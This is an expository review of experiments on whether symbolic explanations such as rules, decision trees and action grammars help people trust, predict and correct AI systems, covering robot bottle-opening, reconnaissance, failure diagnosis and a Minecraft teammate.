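# Do symbolic explanations help people trust and correct neural decisions in joint human-AI tasks?

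## What a symbolic explanation is and how its help is measured

A symbolic explanation describes how a decision was made, using discrete, readable parts with fixed meanings. Examples include if-then rules, decision trees, short programs, logical formulas, action grammars and named concepts. Researchers add these explanations to neural networks in the hope that people working with a network will follow it when it is right, notice when it is wrong and correct it.

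People who see only a neural network's output need an explanation because they have little to compare the output with. The network takes its input (camera pixels, blood values, words) as a list of numbers and passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. The option with the highest final score becomes the decision. Training sets the weights, often millions or more, and no single weight has a meaning that a person could look up.

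In much of the research, an AI recommends and a person makes the final decision. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments of this type in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, with tasks including bail decisions, COVID-19 diagnosis, chess and counting jellybeans. When the AI is a robot or game partner, it instead acts by itself, and the person works beside it, interrupts it or edits it. Such an agent's policy is the rule or network that chooses its next action based on the current situation.

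### One decision in three notations

Take a delivery cart in a hospital corridor. It has two readings, the distance to the nearest person and the charge in its battery, and three possible actions: stop, go to the charger, carry on. At this moment the battery is at 15 per cent, someone is standing a metre and a half ahead, and the cart stops. A rule for that decision would be: *if a person is closer than 2 metres, stop*. The battery does not come into it. A decision tree sets out the whole policy as a series of questions:

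```
Is a person closer than 2 metres?
  yes -> stop
  no  -> Is the battery below 20 per cent?
           yes -> go to the charger
           no  -> carry on
```

The same policy as a short program:

```
def next_action(distance, battery):
    if distance < 2:
        return "stop"
    if battery < 20:
        return "go to the charger"
    return "carry on"
```

A reader can also work out from the tree or the program that the cart would have left for the charger if the corridor had been empty. The two notations are equivalent for a policy this small. Programs are the more natural choice when a decision needs memory or repetition, such as waiting until the corridor has been clear for five seconds.

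The remaining forms are logical formulas, action grammars and named concepts. A logical formula states a constraint, for instance that the cart is stationary whenever a person is closer than 2 metres, but doesn't specify what the cart does the rest of the time. An action grammar lists the ways a task breaks down into steps. For example, a delivery consists of loading, travelling and unloading, in that order. Named concepts are labelled quantities, such as "person ahead" or "battery low", that sit between a network's input and its output.

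Heatmaps over images and highlighted words in text are not symbolic explanations, because they mark where something mattered without stating what it meant. Free prose is a borderline case because it consists of discrete words whose meanings are not fixed. Most of the evidence on whether explanations help people comes from these other kinds of explanation, so it can serve as a baseline for symbolic explanations but cannot establish whether they help.

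### Where the symbols come from

A tree on a screen looks the same whatever its connection to the decision, and the connection can take three forms.

The tree may itself be the policy that controls the cart. The explanation then cannot misdescribe how the cart makes decisions, but there is no neural network to explain. Some experiments on joint human-AI work use hand-written or tree-shaped policies as stand-ins for neural ones. Their results apply to neural networks only if someone can produce an equally accurate account of a network.

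Alternatively, a network drives the cart and the tree, called a surrogate, imitates it. An engineer runs the network on many situations, records what it does in each and fits the tree to those records. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network. At 95 per cent fidelity the two disagree in one situation out of twenty, and some of those situations may be dangerous. Suppose the network fails to stop for people in dark clothing. A tree with no question about clothing will still show "stop" for them, and its overall fidelity can still be high. Some surrogates cover only inputs similar to the one being explained. The anchor method, for example, produces one if-then rule per prediction.

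The connection is looser when a language model writes an answer and a justification alongside it. The justification may look like a proof or a program, but nothing guarantees that the answer depends on it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the two as separate parts of a response and set aside any reasoning the model does not display. If a computer instead runs the program and uses its result as the answer, the program is the policy for that case, although it may still be the wrong program for the question.

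### What researchers measure

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate how reliable or competent a system seems. Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects the AI's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser but turn down one particular recommendation.

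Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the AI's reliability.

Counting acceptances doesn't show whether the advice changed anything, because a person who accepts a correct answer may already have had it in mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a decision before they see the AI's advice and a final decision afterwards, and set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In the remaining cases, either the person began wrong and then accepted or refused correct advice, or the person began right and then resisted or followed wrong advice.

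Error detection is recognising that a particular output is wrong. Someone who detects an error may not be able to repair it. For example, a nurse may see that the cart has wrongly stopped for a coat stand but not know which line of the tree to change. Being able to predict the AI's behaviour, which researchers test by showing people a new situation and asking what the AI will do, does not guarantee error detection either. Anyone who has learned the tree above can predict the cart's behaviour perfectly, but may not recognise when 2 metres is too short a stopping distance. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish predicting a model's output from judging whether a given answer is correct.

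Team performance is the accuracy, speed or score of the person and the AI together. When it exceeds what either achieves alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

Many papers also use the phrase "appropriate reliance", which has at least two senses that Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish in *In Search of Verifiability*. Reliance is appropriate in the outcome sense when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and in the strategic sense when they defer to whichever party is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld prefer the strategic sense. They give the example of two identical loan applications that receive identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice was appropriate by outcome in only one case, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Counts of overreliance and underreliance use the outcome sense, so when a task involves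 chance, some of the errors they record are due to bad luck.

### Why a trust rating cannot stand in for reliance

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the two kinds of measure overlap, and so whether a questionnaire at the end of an experiment is enough. In the online study, 298 people played the part of staff in a university support office and judged from student records whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI offered a prediction for every student and was wrong on four. The researchers fixed its answers in advance because real models scored above 95 per cent on this data, which would have left people with little to contribute. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted in green or red the three features of the record that best fitted the prediction.

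Trust ratings correlated weakly (r = .25) with how often people agreed with the AI. Among people who first gave their own answer, the ratings correlated equally weakly with how often they switched to the AI's. Trust ratings therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variation in each behaviour. The two behavioural measures correlated with each other at r = .70. Other factors affected the ratings but not behaviour. For example, people who felt they knew the domain reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more often.

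Asking people for a first answer raised overreliance in this study. The method of Schemmer and colleagues, which asks for a first answer to make reliance easier to measure, may therefore also change how much people rely on the AI.

In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more (r = .26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (r = -.29). A rise in trust after an explanation appears could therefore accompany either better judgement or less scrutiny. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of those studies and worsened it in five; six reported no explicit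 effect.

### How acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Measuring behaviour is also not enough if the only figure is how often people agree with the AI. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person who rejects the AI's answer then gives the other one, which is correct if the AI was wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 80 |
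| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 19 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 90 | 99 |
| Correct decisions by the team | 76 + 6 = 82 | 80 + 1 = 81 |

The explanation reduces underreliance from 4 cases in 80 to none, but it raises overreliance from 70 per cent to 95 per cent. The team therefore gains four correct decisions and loses five. An experimenter who reported only acceptance would report a success, and the participants might well agree, since they now accept nearly all of the AI's proposals.

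If the AI is instead right 95 times in 100, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the team scores about 92 without the explanation and about 95 with it. The explanation still makes people less vigilant, but this now raises the score because there are so few errors to miss. Whether an explanation "improves performance" therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI already is, and an experiment with a very accurate AI is a poor test of whether people notice its mistakes.

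### The record for explanations of every kind

In the earlier studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues examined in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations had made human-AI teams more accurate, but the AI alone would have done better than the team. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 crowdworkers took part in each condition. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, picked by software or by a human expert; for the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent on the reviews, so simply copying the AI, which was right on 84 per cent, would not earn it.

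The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Adding an explanation of that answer gave 88 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and no type of explanation was significantly better than showing the answer and confidence alone on any task. Bansal and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right, and found the mechanism described in the worked example. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, which may be why the explanations did not persuade them.

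The same pattern appears in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Effects were measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = -0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Relative skill mattered far more. Teams outperformed the better partner where the people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46) and did worse than the better partner where the AI was stronger (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

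Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the earlier analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. However, the analysis was exploratory, and these gains also grow when people defer more often to an AI that is better than they are.

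*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear success of the kind that averages can hide. Workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of electronic products for defects with the help of an AI quality score. Half of them also saw a heatmap marking where the suspected defect was. The heatmap group's balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless products, was 96.3 per cent, against 88.6 per cent for workers with the score alone. The heatmap group accepted more of the AI's right answers and overruled 96.9 per cent of its wrong ones, against 86.4 per cent for the other group.

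A parallel experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays found a smaller gain, with accuracy of 83.8 per cent with heatmaps against 79.1 per cent without. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions (50.8 per cent against 57.7), but their accuracy rose because they also rejected fewer of its correct ones. Neither experiment included people working without AI, so neither can fully establish complementary performance. They do show that explanations can help experts at real work, and that a team's accuracy can improve even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

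### The proposal that explanations help when they are cheap to check

One possible difference between the factory and beer-review tasks is that a worker can see from the marked spot, within a second or two, whether a component is missing, whereas a reader cannot tell from the highlighted words alone whether the whole review is favourable.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed that intuition into a theory that overreliance is a choice based on effort. In their theory, people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against the ease of accepting its answer, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than the alternatives. They argue that explanations didn't reduce overreliance in most earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort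 as doing the task.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In the explanation condition, a coloured line showed the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are laborious to solve alone, but not in small and medium mazes. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which fits the idea that people choose whether to rely on the AI. When the researchers changed the line's colour at the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

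In one condition, participants received the same path as a written list of moves (left, up, right, up). The list is fully symbolic, with discrete parts whose meanings are fixed, and it contains everything needed to catch a mistake. But it did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. Following dozens of written moves through a maze is hard, and participants did not do it.

The mazes made it easier to find support for the theory, because every wrong answer came with a visibly illegal path and anyone who checked was bound to find the fault. Real errors are seldom so clearly marked. Lai and colleagues point out that artificial tasks in general give researchers control, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

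Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, explanations brought no complementary performance, and in three, the teams did as well without explanations. Explanations clearly helped in the other five, and Fok and Weld judged that all five allowed verification. The table is suggestive, but they classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published.

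Studies of language models have found similar results. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a larger preregistered experiment in which explanations by themselves increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies, which readers can check, were associated with less overreliance.

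It follows, as Fok and Weld accept, that for a single decision an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than its ability to expose a wrong answer. Policies, surrogates and accompanying justifications may or may not have this ability. The cart's tree describes the cart perfectly but gives a bystander no way to judge whether 2 metres is enough. A quotation from a reliable source can settle whether an answer is right even if the quotation played no part in producing that answer.

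If this proposal is right, a symbolic explanation in the cases that follow should reduce overreliance when a person can check part of it against something they can see, such as a robot's next step against the object in its gripper, with less effort than making the decision themselves. It should help little with a forecast of whether someone will reoffend, however short and clear the rule, because the user can't check the outcome in advance, and it may make people more willing to accept errors. When someone edits a tree to change what an agent does, fidelity matters as much as ease of checking, because the tree needs to match the agent's policy.

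## A robot that shows its planned steps while opening medicine bottles

Medicine bottles with safety caps are hard for a robot to learn to open because video shows a hand turning the cap but not the push or pinch that releases the lock. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that learned the task from people and displayed its planned steps as it worked. They then tested whether the display made people trust the robot.

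The robot combined an action grammar with a neural network that interpreted touch. Because the grammar helps choose the actions, the display doesn't need a separate model to approximate the robot's decisions, but it leaves out the network's contribution.

### How the robot chooses its next step

The researchers recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove that measured the pose of the hand and the forces on it. Of these, 29 used a bottle with no lock, 23 used one with a push-and-twist lock and 12 used one with a pinch-and-twist lock. They labelled each demonstration as a sequence of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. An algorithm then inferred a grammar from the sequences, as a linguist might infer a language's grammar from example sentences.

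The grammar takes the form of an And-Or graph. An And-node splits a task into parts that follow one another in a fixed order, an Or-node offers alternatives with a probability for each, and the end points are single actions. The algorithm scores a candidate grammar G against the demonstrated sequences x₁, x₂, … as follows:

score(G) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) × p(x₁ | G) × p(x₂ | G) × …

The first factor penalises large grammars (‖G‖ is the grammar's size and α a constant), and the others favour grammars that make the demonstrations likely. Without the penalty, a grammar could simply list all 64 sequences. The finished grammar can plan on its own because it gives a probability for each permitted next action after any series of steps, but it doesn't use touch data from the gripper.

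The touch network supplies that information. A hand and a gripper produce very different readings, so the network first learns to compress the glove's 80 measurements into eight numbers. It then learns to convert the gripper's four readings (its position and three forces) into the same eight numbers. It uses these eight numbers and the current action to predict what a human demonstrator would do next, but it has no record of earlier steps.

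A parser, an algorithm that fits sequences to a grammar, combines the grammar's probabilities with the touch network's. In one of the paper's example grammars, a grasp leads to a push with probability 0.6 and to a pinch with probability 0.4. Suppose the touch network gives 0.2 to push, 0.7 to pinch and 0.1 to pulling the cap straight off. Multiplying gives 0.12 for push and 0.28 for pinch, so the robot pinches, even though a push is more likely under the grammar alone. Pulling scores zero because this grammar doesn't allow it directly after a grasp. The real parser makes this calculation over whole sequences of actions.

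Edmonds and colleagues ran the grammar alone, the network alone and the combination 31 times each on five bottles, two of which were new to the robot. The combination opened bottles more often than the grammar (p = .0015) or the network (p < .001). The grammar and the network had similar success rates overall, but the network did better on the pinch lock, where touch matters most, and the grammar did better on the new bottles.

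### What people saw and how they responded

The human experiment had 150 psychology students in five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed to open it once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw one of these displays:

- **Symbolic panel:** the robot's planned actions, updated live at each step.
- **Haptic panel:** a picture of the gripper, with a palm that turned from green to red as the force increased.
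- **Combined panel:** both of these side by side.
- **Text panel:** a short summary, after the video, of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote it themselves from the robot's action plan.

Only the symbolic panel, whether shown alone or in the combination, fully fits the definition of a symbolic explanation. The haptic panel resembles a heatmap. The text panel names discrete actions, but in free prose.

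Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new run without any panel. The video stopped after each action, and they had to predict the next action from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Group | Average trust (0–100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 71.7 | 48.1% |
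| Text | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Haptic | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Combined | 82.6 | 64.4% |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ, found differences between the groups in both trust (p = .026) and prediction (p = .017). Trust was higher with the symbolic panel than with no panel (p = .027) or text (p = .030), and higher with the combined panel than with no panel (p = .019) or text (p = .022). Prediction was better in the combined (p = .002), symbolic (p = .004) and text (p = .036) groups than in the group with no panel. No other pair of groups differed significantly on either measure, including any pair with the haptic group.

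These pairwise results need some caution because five groups make ten possible pairs, and the more pairs researchers test, the more likely it is that one will pass the usual threshold of .05 by chance. Edmonds and colleagues used ordinary t tests at that threshold and describe no correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so p would have to be below .005. The prediction results for the symbolic and combined panels pass, but none of the trust results do. The trust results would fail even if only the four comparisons with the no-panel group counted, which would set the threshold at .0125. Bonferroni is strict, and the overall test still suggests that trust differed between some groups, but the experiment gives better evidence that the panels made the robot predictable than that they made it trusted.

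Statistical correction can change whether a result is significant. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated an assistive robot as more dependable with one explanation design than with another, but the p-value rose from .047 to .134 after correction, above the usual .05 threshold.

The experiment also doesn't establish that symbols earn more trust than a display of forces, because the six-point gap between the symbolic and haptic groups was not significant. The researchers had excluded 13 people who failed a comprehension test on the haptic panel. If only people who saw that panel took the test, the exclusions removed the most confused participants from only the haptic and combined groups.

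### The part that won trust and the parts that opened bottles

Edmonds and colleagues stress that the components a robot needs to perform well can differ from those that best explain its behavior. The robot performed best when it used both the grammar and the touch network, but adding the haptic panel to the symbolic one raised people's trust by only 0.7 points and their correct predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that robots should include components that gain people's trust as well as those that perform the task.

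A robot running on the grammar alone could show the same symbolic panel, and might earn about as much trust while opening fewer bottles. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone watched the same two runs and the robot's reliability never varied. The researchers also didn't define a correct level of trust. Participants had seen one success in two attempts, so the symbolic panel's extra ten points could reflect less unwarranted doubt or more unwarranted confidence.

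The study's second measure of trust was prediction accuracy, on the grounds that people trust machines whose behaviour they can predict. But a robot that always fails in the same way is also predictable. The prediction test used a successful run, so participants didn't have to recognise that the robot was about to make a mistake. They also could not stop or correct the robot.

The text panel's weak result is also hard to interpret. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that an explanation should be symbolic and closely timed to the robot's actions. Their text appeared after the run and gave less detail than the symbolic panel, so either difference could explain the result.

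Watching a robot succeed or fail may affect trust more than any panel. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) had participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss after each video. This gives a clearer benchmark than a rating, because betting on the robot makes sense only for someone who expects it to succeed more than half the time. After a failure, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation.

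### Explanations during joint work

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, used And-Or graphs in a cooking game that a person and a robot play together in real time. A planner chooses the robot's actions, rather than a neural network. The robot infers from the person's movements which plan they are following, and if it differs from its own, the robot states both partners' current goals and next actions. For example, it may tell the person that it is preparing the lettuce and expects them to fetch the plate. These explanations improved the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot. However, the method treats the robot's plan as correct, so it helps people follow the robot but not catch its mistakes.

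*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) used simulated reconnaissance missions to test whether people could catch a robot's mistakes, varying both the robot's ability and its explanations. Participants searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the search had to start again. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its verdicts was wrong.

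This robot ran on a partially observable Markov decision process, a model that assigns probabilities to facts the robot can't observe directly and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It had no neural network either. Templates turned parts of the model into sentences. One explanation gave the robot's confidence in its verdict, for example 78 per cent, and the other listed what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. The sensor list is symbolic because it consists of named findings with fixed meanings. The confidence figure is only marginally symbolic, because it gives no reason for the verdict.

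| Average result | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in faulty robot (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Trust in faultless robot (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Correct decisions, faulty robot | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Correct decisions, faultless robot | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Missions completed, faulty robot | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success when the robot was faulty, but neither made a significant difference when it was faultless. How often people followed the faulty robot didn't change significantly, but the averages suggest that both overreliance and underreliance fell. If one verdict in six was wrong for every participant, the averages imply that people followed about 57 per cent of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 34 per cent with sensor readings and 28 per cent with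 the confidence figure. The share of correct verdicts they followed rose from about 78 per cent without an explanation to 91 per cent with sensor readings and 96 per cent with the confidence figure. These estimates are rough, since restarted missions changed the mix of buildings.

Without explanations, people trusted the faultless robot about two points more than the faulty one, but with the confidence figure, they trusted the two almost equally. Their trust therefore reflected the difference in the robots' reliability less accurately, even though they became better at judging individual verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations raised people's trust ratings for the faulty robot by making it more useful.

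The same team's companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), draws on overlapping data and adds an explanation that reported the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. People working with the faulty robot made 74.0 per cent of decisions correctly with this explanation, hardly more than with none. They could learn that the camera was unreliable but couldn't tell when it had missed someone. Reporting the microphone as well gave people something to check the camera against, because it could pick up an unfriendly conversation. This fits the proposal that explanations reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to spot, although the researchers had also removed a sentence of advice about the gear.

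The companion paper also shows two weaknesses in the comparison. The researchers tested the no-explanation and two-sensor versions first, then added the more successful explanations in a second round. They also excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all of whom had been receiving explanations, so the results for explanations come from those who persisted.

### A one-sentence rule for a supervisor with other work

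People who supervise a robot often have other work to do at the same time. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while a small real robot drove across an illustrated map. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares, such as comets on a map of space. Half of them also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. This single rule is about the simplest symbolic explanation possible. It did not describe a neural network, because the robot followed fixed routes, some of them designed to break the rule.

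The researchers measured trust by how much attention people gave to the game instead of the robot. Over the whole experiment, knowing the rule had no significant effect on this measure or on trust ratings. People who knew the rule pressed more keys and lost fewer games on the first two maps, but not on the third. The interaction between knowing the rule and map was significant for key presses (p = .045) and lost games (p = .014), but the differences on individual maps were not significant. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that explanations help while a robot is new. Since everyone saw the maps in the same order, differences between the maps could also explain why the effect faded.

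Participants reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately whether or not they knew the rule, so knowing the rule could do little to improve error detection. But it did affect how they interpreted the errors. Those who knew the rule were more inclined to say the robot was malfunctioning when it entered a forbidden square, because they knew it wasn't supposed to be there.

### Explanations that help people repair failures

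When a robot stops in the middle of a kitchen, a person can easily see that it has failed, but still has to work out why and what to do. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts animated images of a simulated robot failing to move objects from a table to a counter. Each failure had one of six causes, and participants had to identify the cause and the remedy. They did this without help for six failures, then with the explanation assigned to their group for twelve more.

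The researchers scripted the explanations in ordinary English from three pieces of symbolic content: the action that failed, the last action that succeeded, and the cause. The shortest explanation was only that the robot could not find the object. The fullest added that the robot had finished scanning and that something was hiding the object from view.

People made better diagnoses when the explanation included the cause than when it left the cause out (p = .014) or when they got no explanation (p = .001). Explanations with the cause also led to better choices of remedy than no explanation did (p = .007). These tests did correct for multiple comparisons. The remedy result is more informative than the diagnosis result, because the explanation had already given participants the cause, but they had to work out what to do about it. However, none of the participants repaired a robot.

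In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the fullest type of explanation from the robot's recorded state. Versions of this network produced exactly the right sentence about 82 per cent of the time on average in an office they had not trained on, and the researchers used the best version. People diagnosed failures much better with its sentences than with no explanation (p < .001). They also suggested better remedies, but this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). The network produced only the explanation, not the decision it explained. The scores combine results for correct and incorrect sentences, so they don't show whether people noticed when the network's diagnosis was wrong.

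A more recent experiment had people change what a robot learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns from demonstrations to carry a mug across a table. If the demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the demonstrator was concentrating on something else. With the paper's method, the robot looks for features that vary this way, names one to the person (such as distance to the laptop), and asks for new demonstrations. The explanation is a named concept from the robot's objective, which is a weighted sum of such features and not a neural network.

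Twelve people demonstrated the task on a real robot arm after a bare request, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after hearing which feature was uncertain. The researchers scored how much the new demonstrations improved the objective that the robot learned, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible performance. Performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after the bare request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot's behaviour. The differences were significant (p < .001), though small on this scale. The learning algorithm also gave the named feature extra weight, which is justified only with information about what people were attending to, so the gain came from the explanation and the weighting together. Merker and colleagues ensured that the robot always named the right feature. In ordinary use it would sometimes name the wrong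 one, and people might then correct something the robot had already learned.

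## A Minecraft teammate that displays its decision tree

People working with an AI agent in real time have to read its explanations while doing their own part of the job. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and build with blocks. Seeing the agent's decision tree helped people understand and predict the agent, but it didn't help them finish the job sooner, and explanations slowed skilled players down.

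### The house and the robot's two trees

A player and a software robot had to complete a four-level house of nearly 90 pieces as quickly as possible. Only the player could build, but both could gather wood and stone and make tools, and they exchanged materials through a chest. They couldn't chat, but the player's screen also showed the robot's view of the world.

The robot used two decision trees, each with two questions on the way to one of four outcomes. The first tree inferred what the player was doing, such as building, chopping wood or crafting. The second combined that inference with other facts, such as how much wood was in the chest, to choose the robot's next job. The first tree stayed the same throughout, while the second changed as the house went through five phases. An invented example of the second kind:

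```
Is the player building?
  yes -> Does the chest hold fewer than 4 pieces of wood?
           yes -> chop birch wood
           no  -> mine cobblestone
  no  -> Does the robot have a pickaxe?
           yes -> mine andesite
           no  -> craft a pickaxe
```

Paleja and colleagues designed the trees by hand and tuned them in a pilot study with 30 people so that the robot would be a helpful partner. The trees were stand-ins for ones that a machine-learning system might produce. Because there was no neural network, the displayed tree matched the robot's policy exactly, whereas a surrogate tree that approximates a network might not.

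The researchers compared three displays:

- **No explanation:** only the two views of the game.
- **Status phrase:** the outcomes of the trees, such as "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood".
- **Full tree:** every question and outcome, with the active branch highlighted.

In the example above, someone who saw the status phrase would know that the robot was fetching birch. Someone who saw the tree would also know that the robot would switch to cobblestone once the chest held four pieces of wood.

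### What people understood while watching

The first experiment measured situational awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition from 1988, quoted in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three levels: perceiving the things in the environment, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. In the Minecraft task, perceiving includes knowing what the robot is doing and how much wood is in the chest. Comprehending means knowing which jobs the robot can currently choose and which facts it takes into account. Projecting means working out what it will do next, or what would make it do something else.

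The researchers used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, hides the screen and asks factual questions. Each of the 48 participants watched about ten minutes of play with each display, stopping every two minutes to answer three multiple-choice questions per level.

Perception was about equally good with all three displays, presumably because people could already see both views of the game. Both the status phrase (p < .05) and the tree (p < .001) improved comprehension over no explanation, and the tree improved it more than the phrase did (p < .05). Only the tree significantly improved projection over no explanation (p < .05).

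The comprehension result is less surprising than the projection result. One comprehension question asked whether the robot considers how much wood it is holding, which anyone who remembers the tree can answer. Projection is better evidence of understanding because it requires people to apply the tree to a situation. Edmonds and colleagues' symbolic panel similarly helped people predict a robot's next action. In both experiments, however, participants only watched.

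### What happened when people had to build

For the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each participant first built the house alone while the robot stood idle, then built it three more times with the robot's help, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told participants that the three robots were different, but all three ran the same policy. Before using the tree, participants answered questions to check that they could read one.

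The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided participants into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts". These labels are relative, since everyone knew the game. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree (both p < .05), and they were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without (p < .05), but this result combines the two displays, so it doesn't show whether the phrase alone would have slowed them down.

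The researchers also varied how much of the policy people saw. Half saw information from both trees, and half saw only the robot's choice of job, without its inference about the player. Experts built faster with this partial information (p < .05), but it made no significant difference to novices.

The groups are small, with 17 experts split between full and partial information. The experts' slowdown, t(33) = 2.09, has a p-value of about .04, so a few different building times could have pushed it above the usual .05 threshold.

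Paleja and colleagues also chose the split after seeing the solo times, and they tested the two groups separately. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* explains that such a split treats people with different scores as identical if they fall on the same side of the line, which tends to weaken real effects. That would make a true difference harder to find, so it doesn't account for these results. The greater risk is that choosing the groups afterwards gives researchers an extra chance to find a pattern that is due to luck. A new experiment could settle this by keeping solo speed as a continuous measure and testing a prediction, made in advance, that explanations help less as speed increases.

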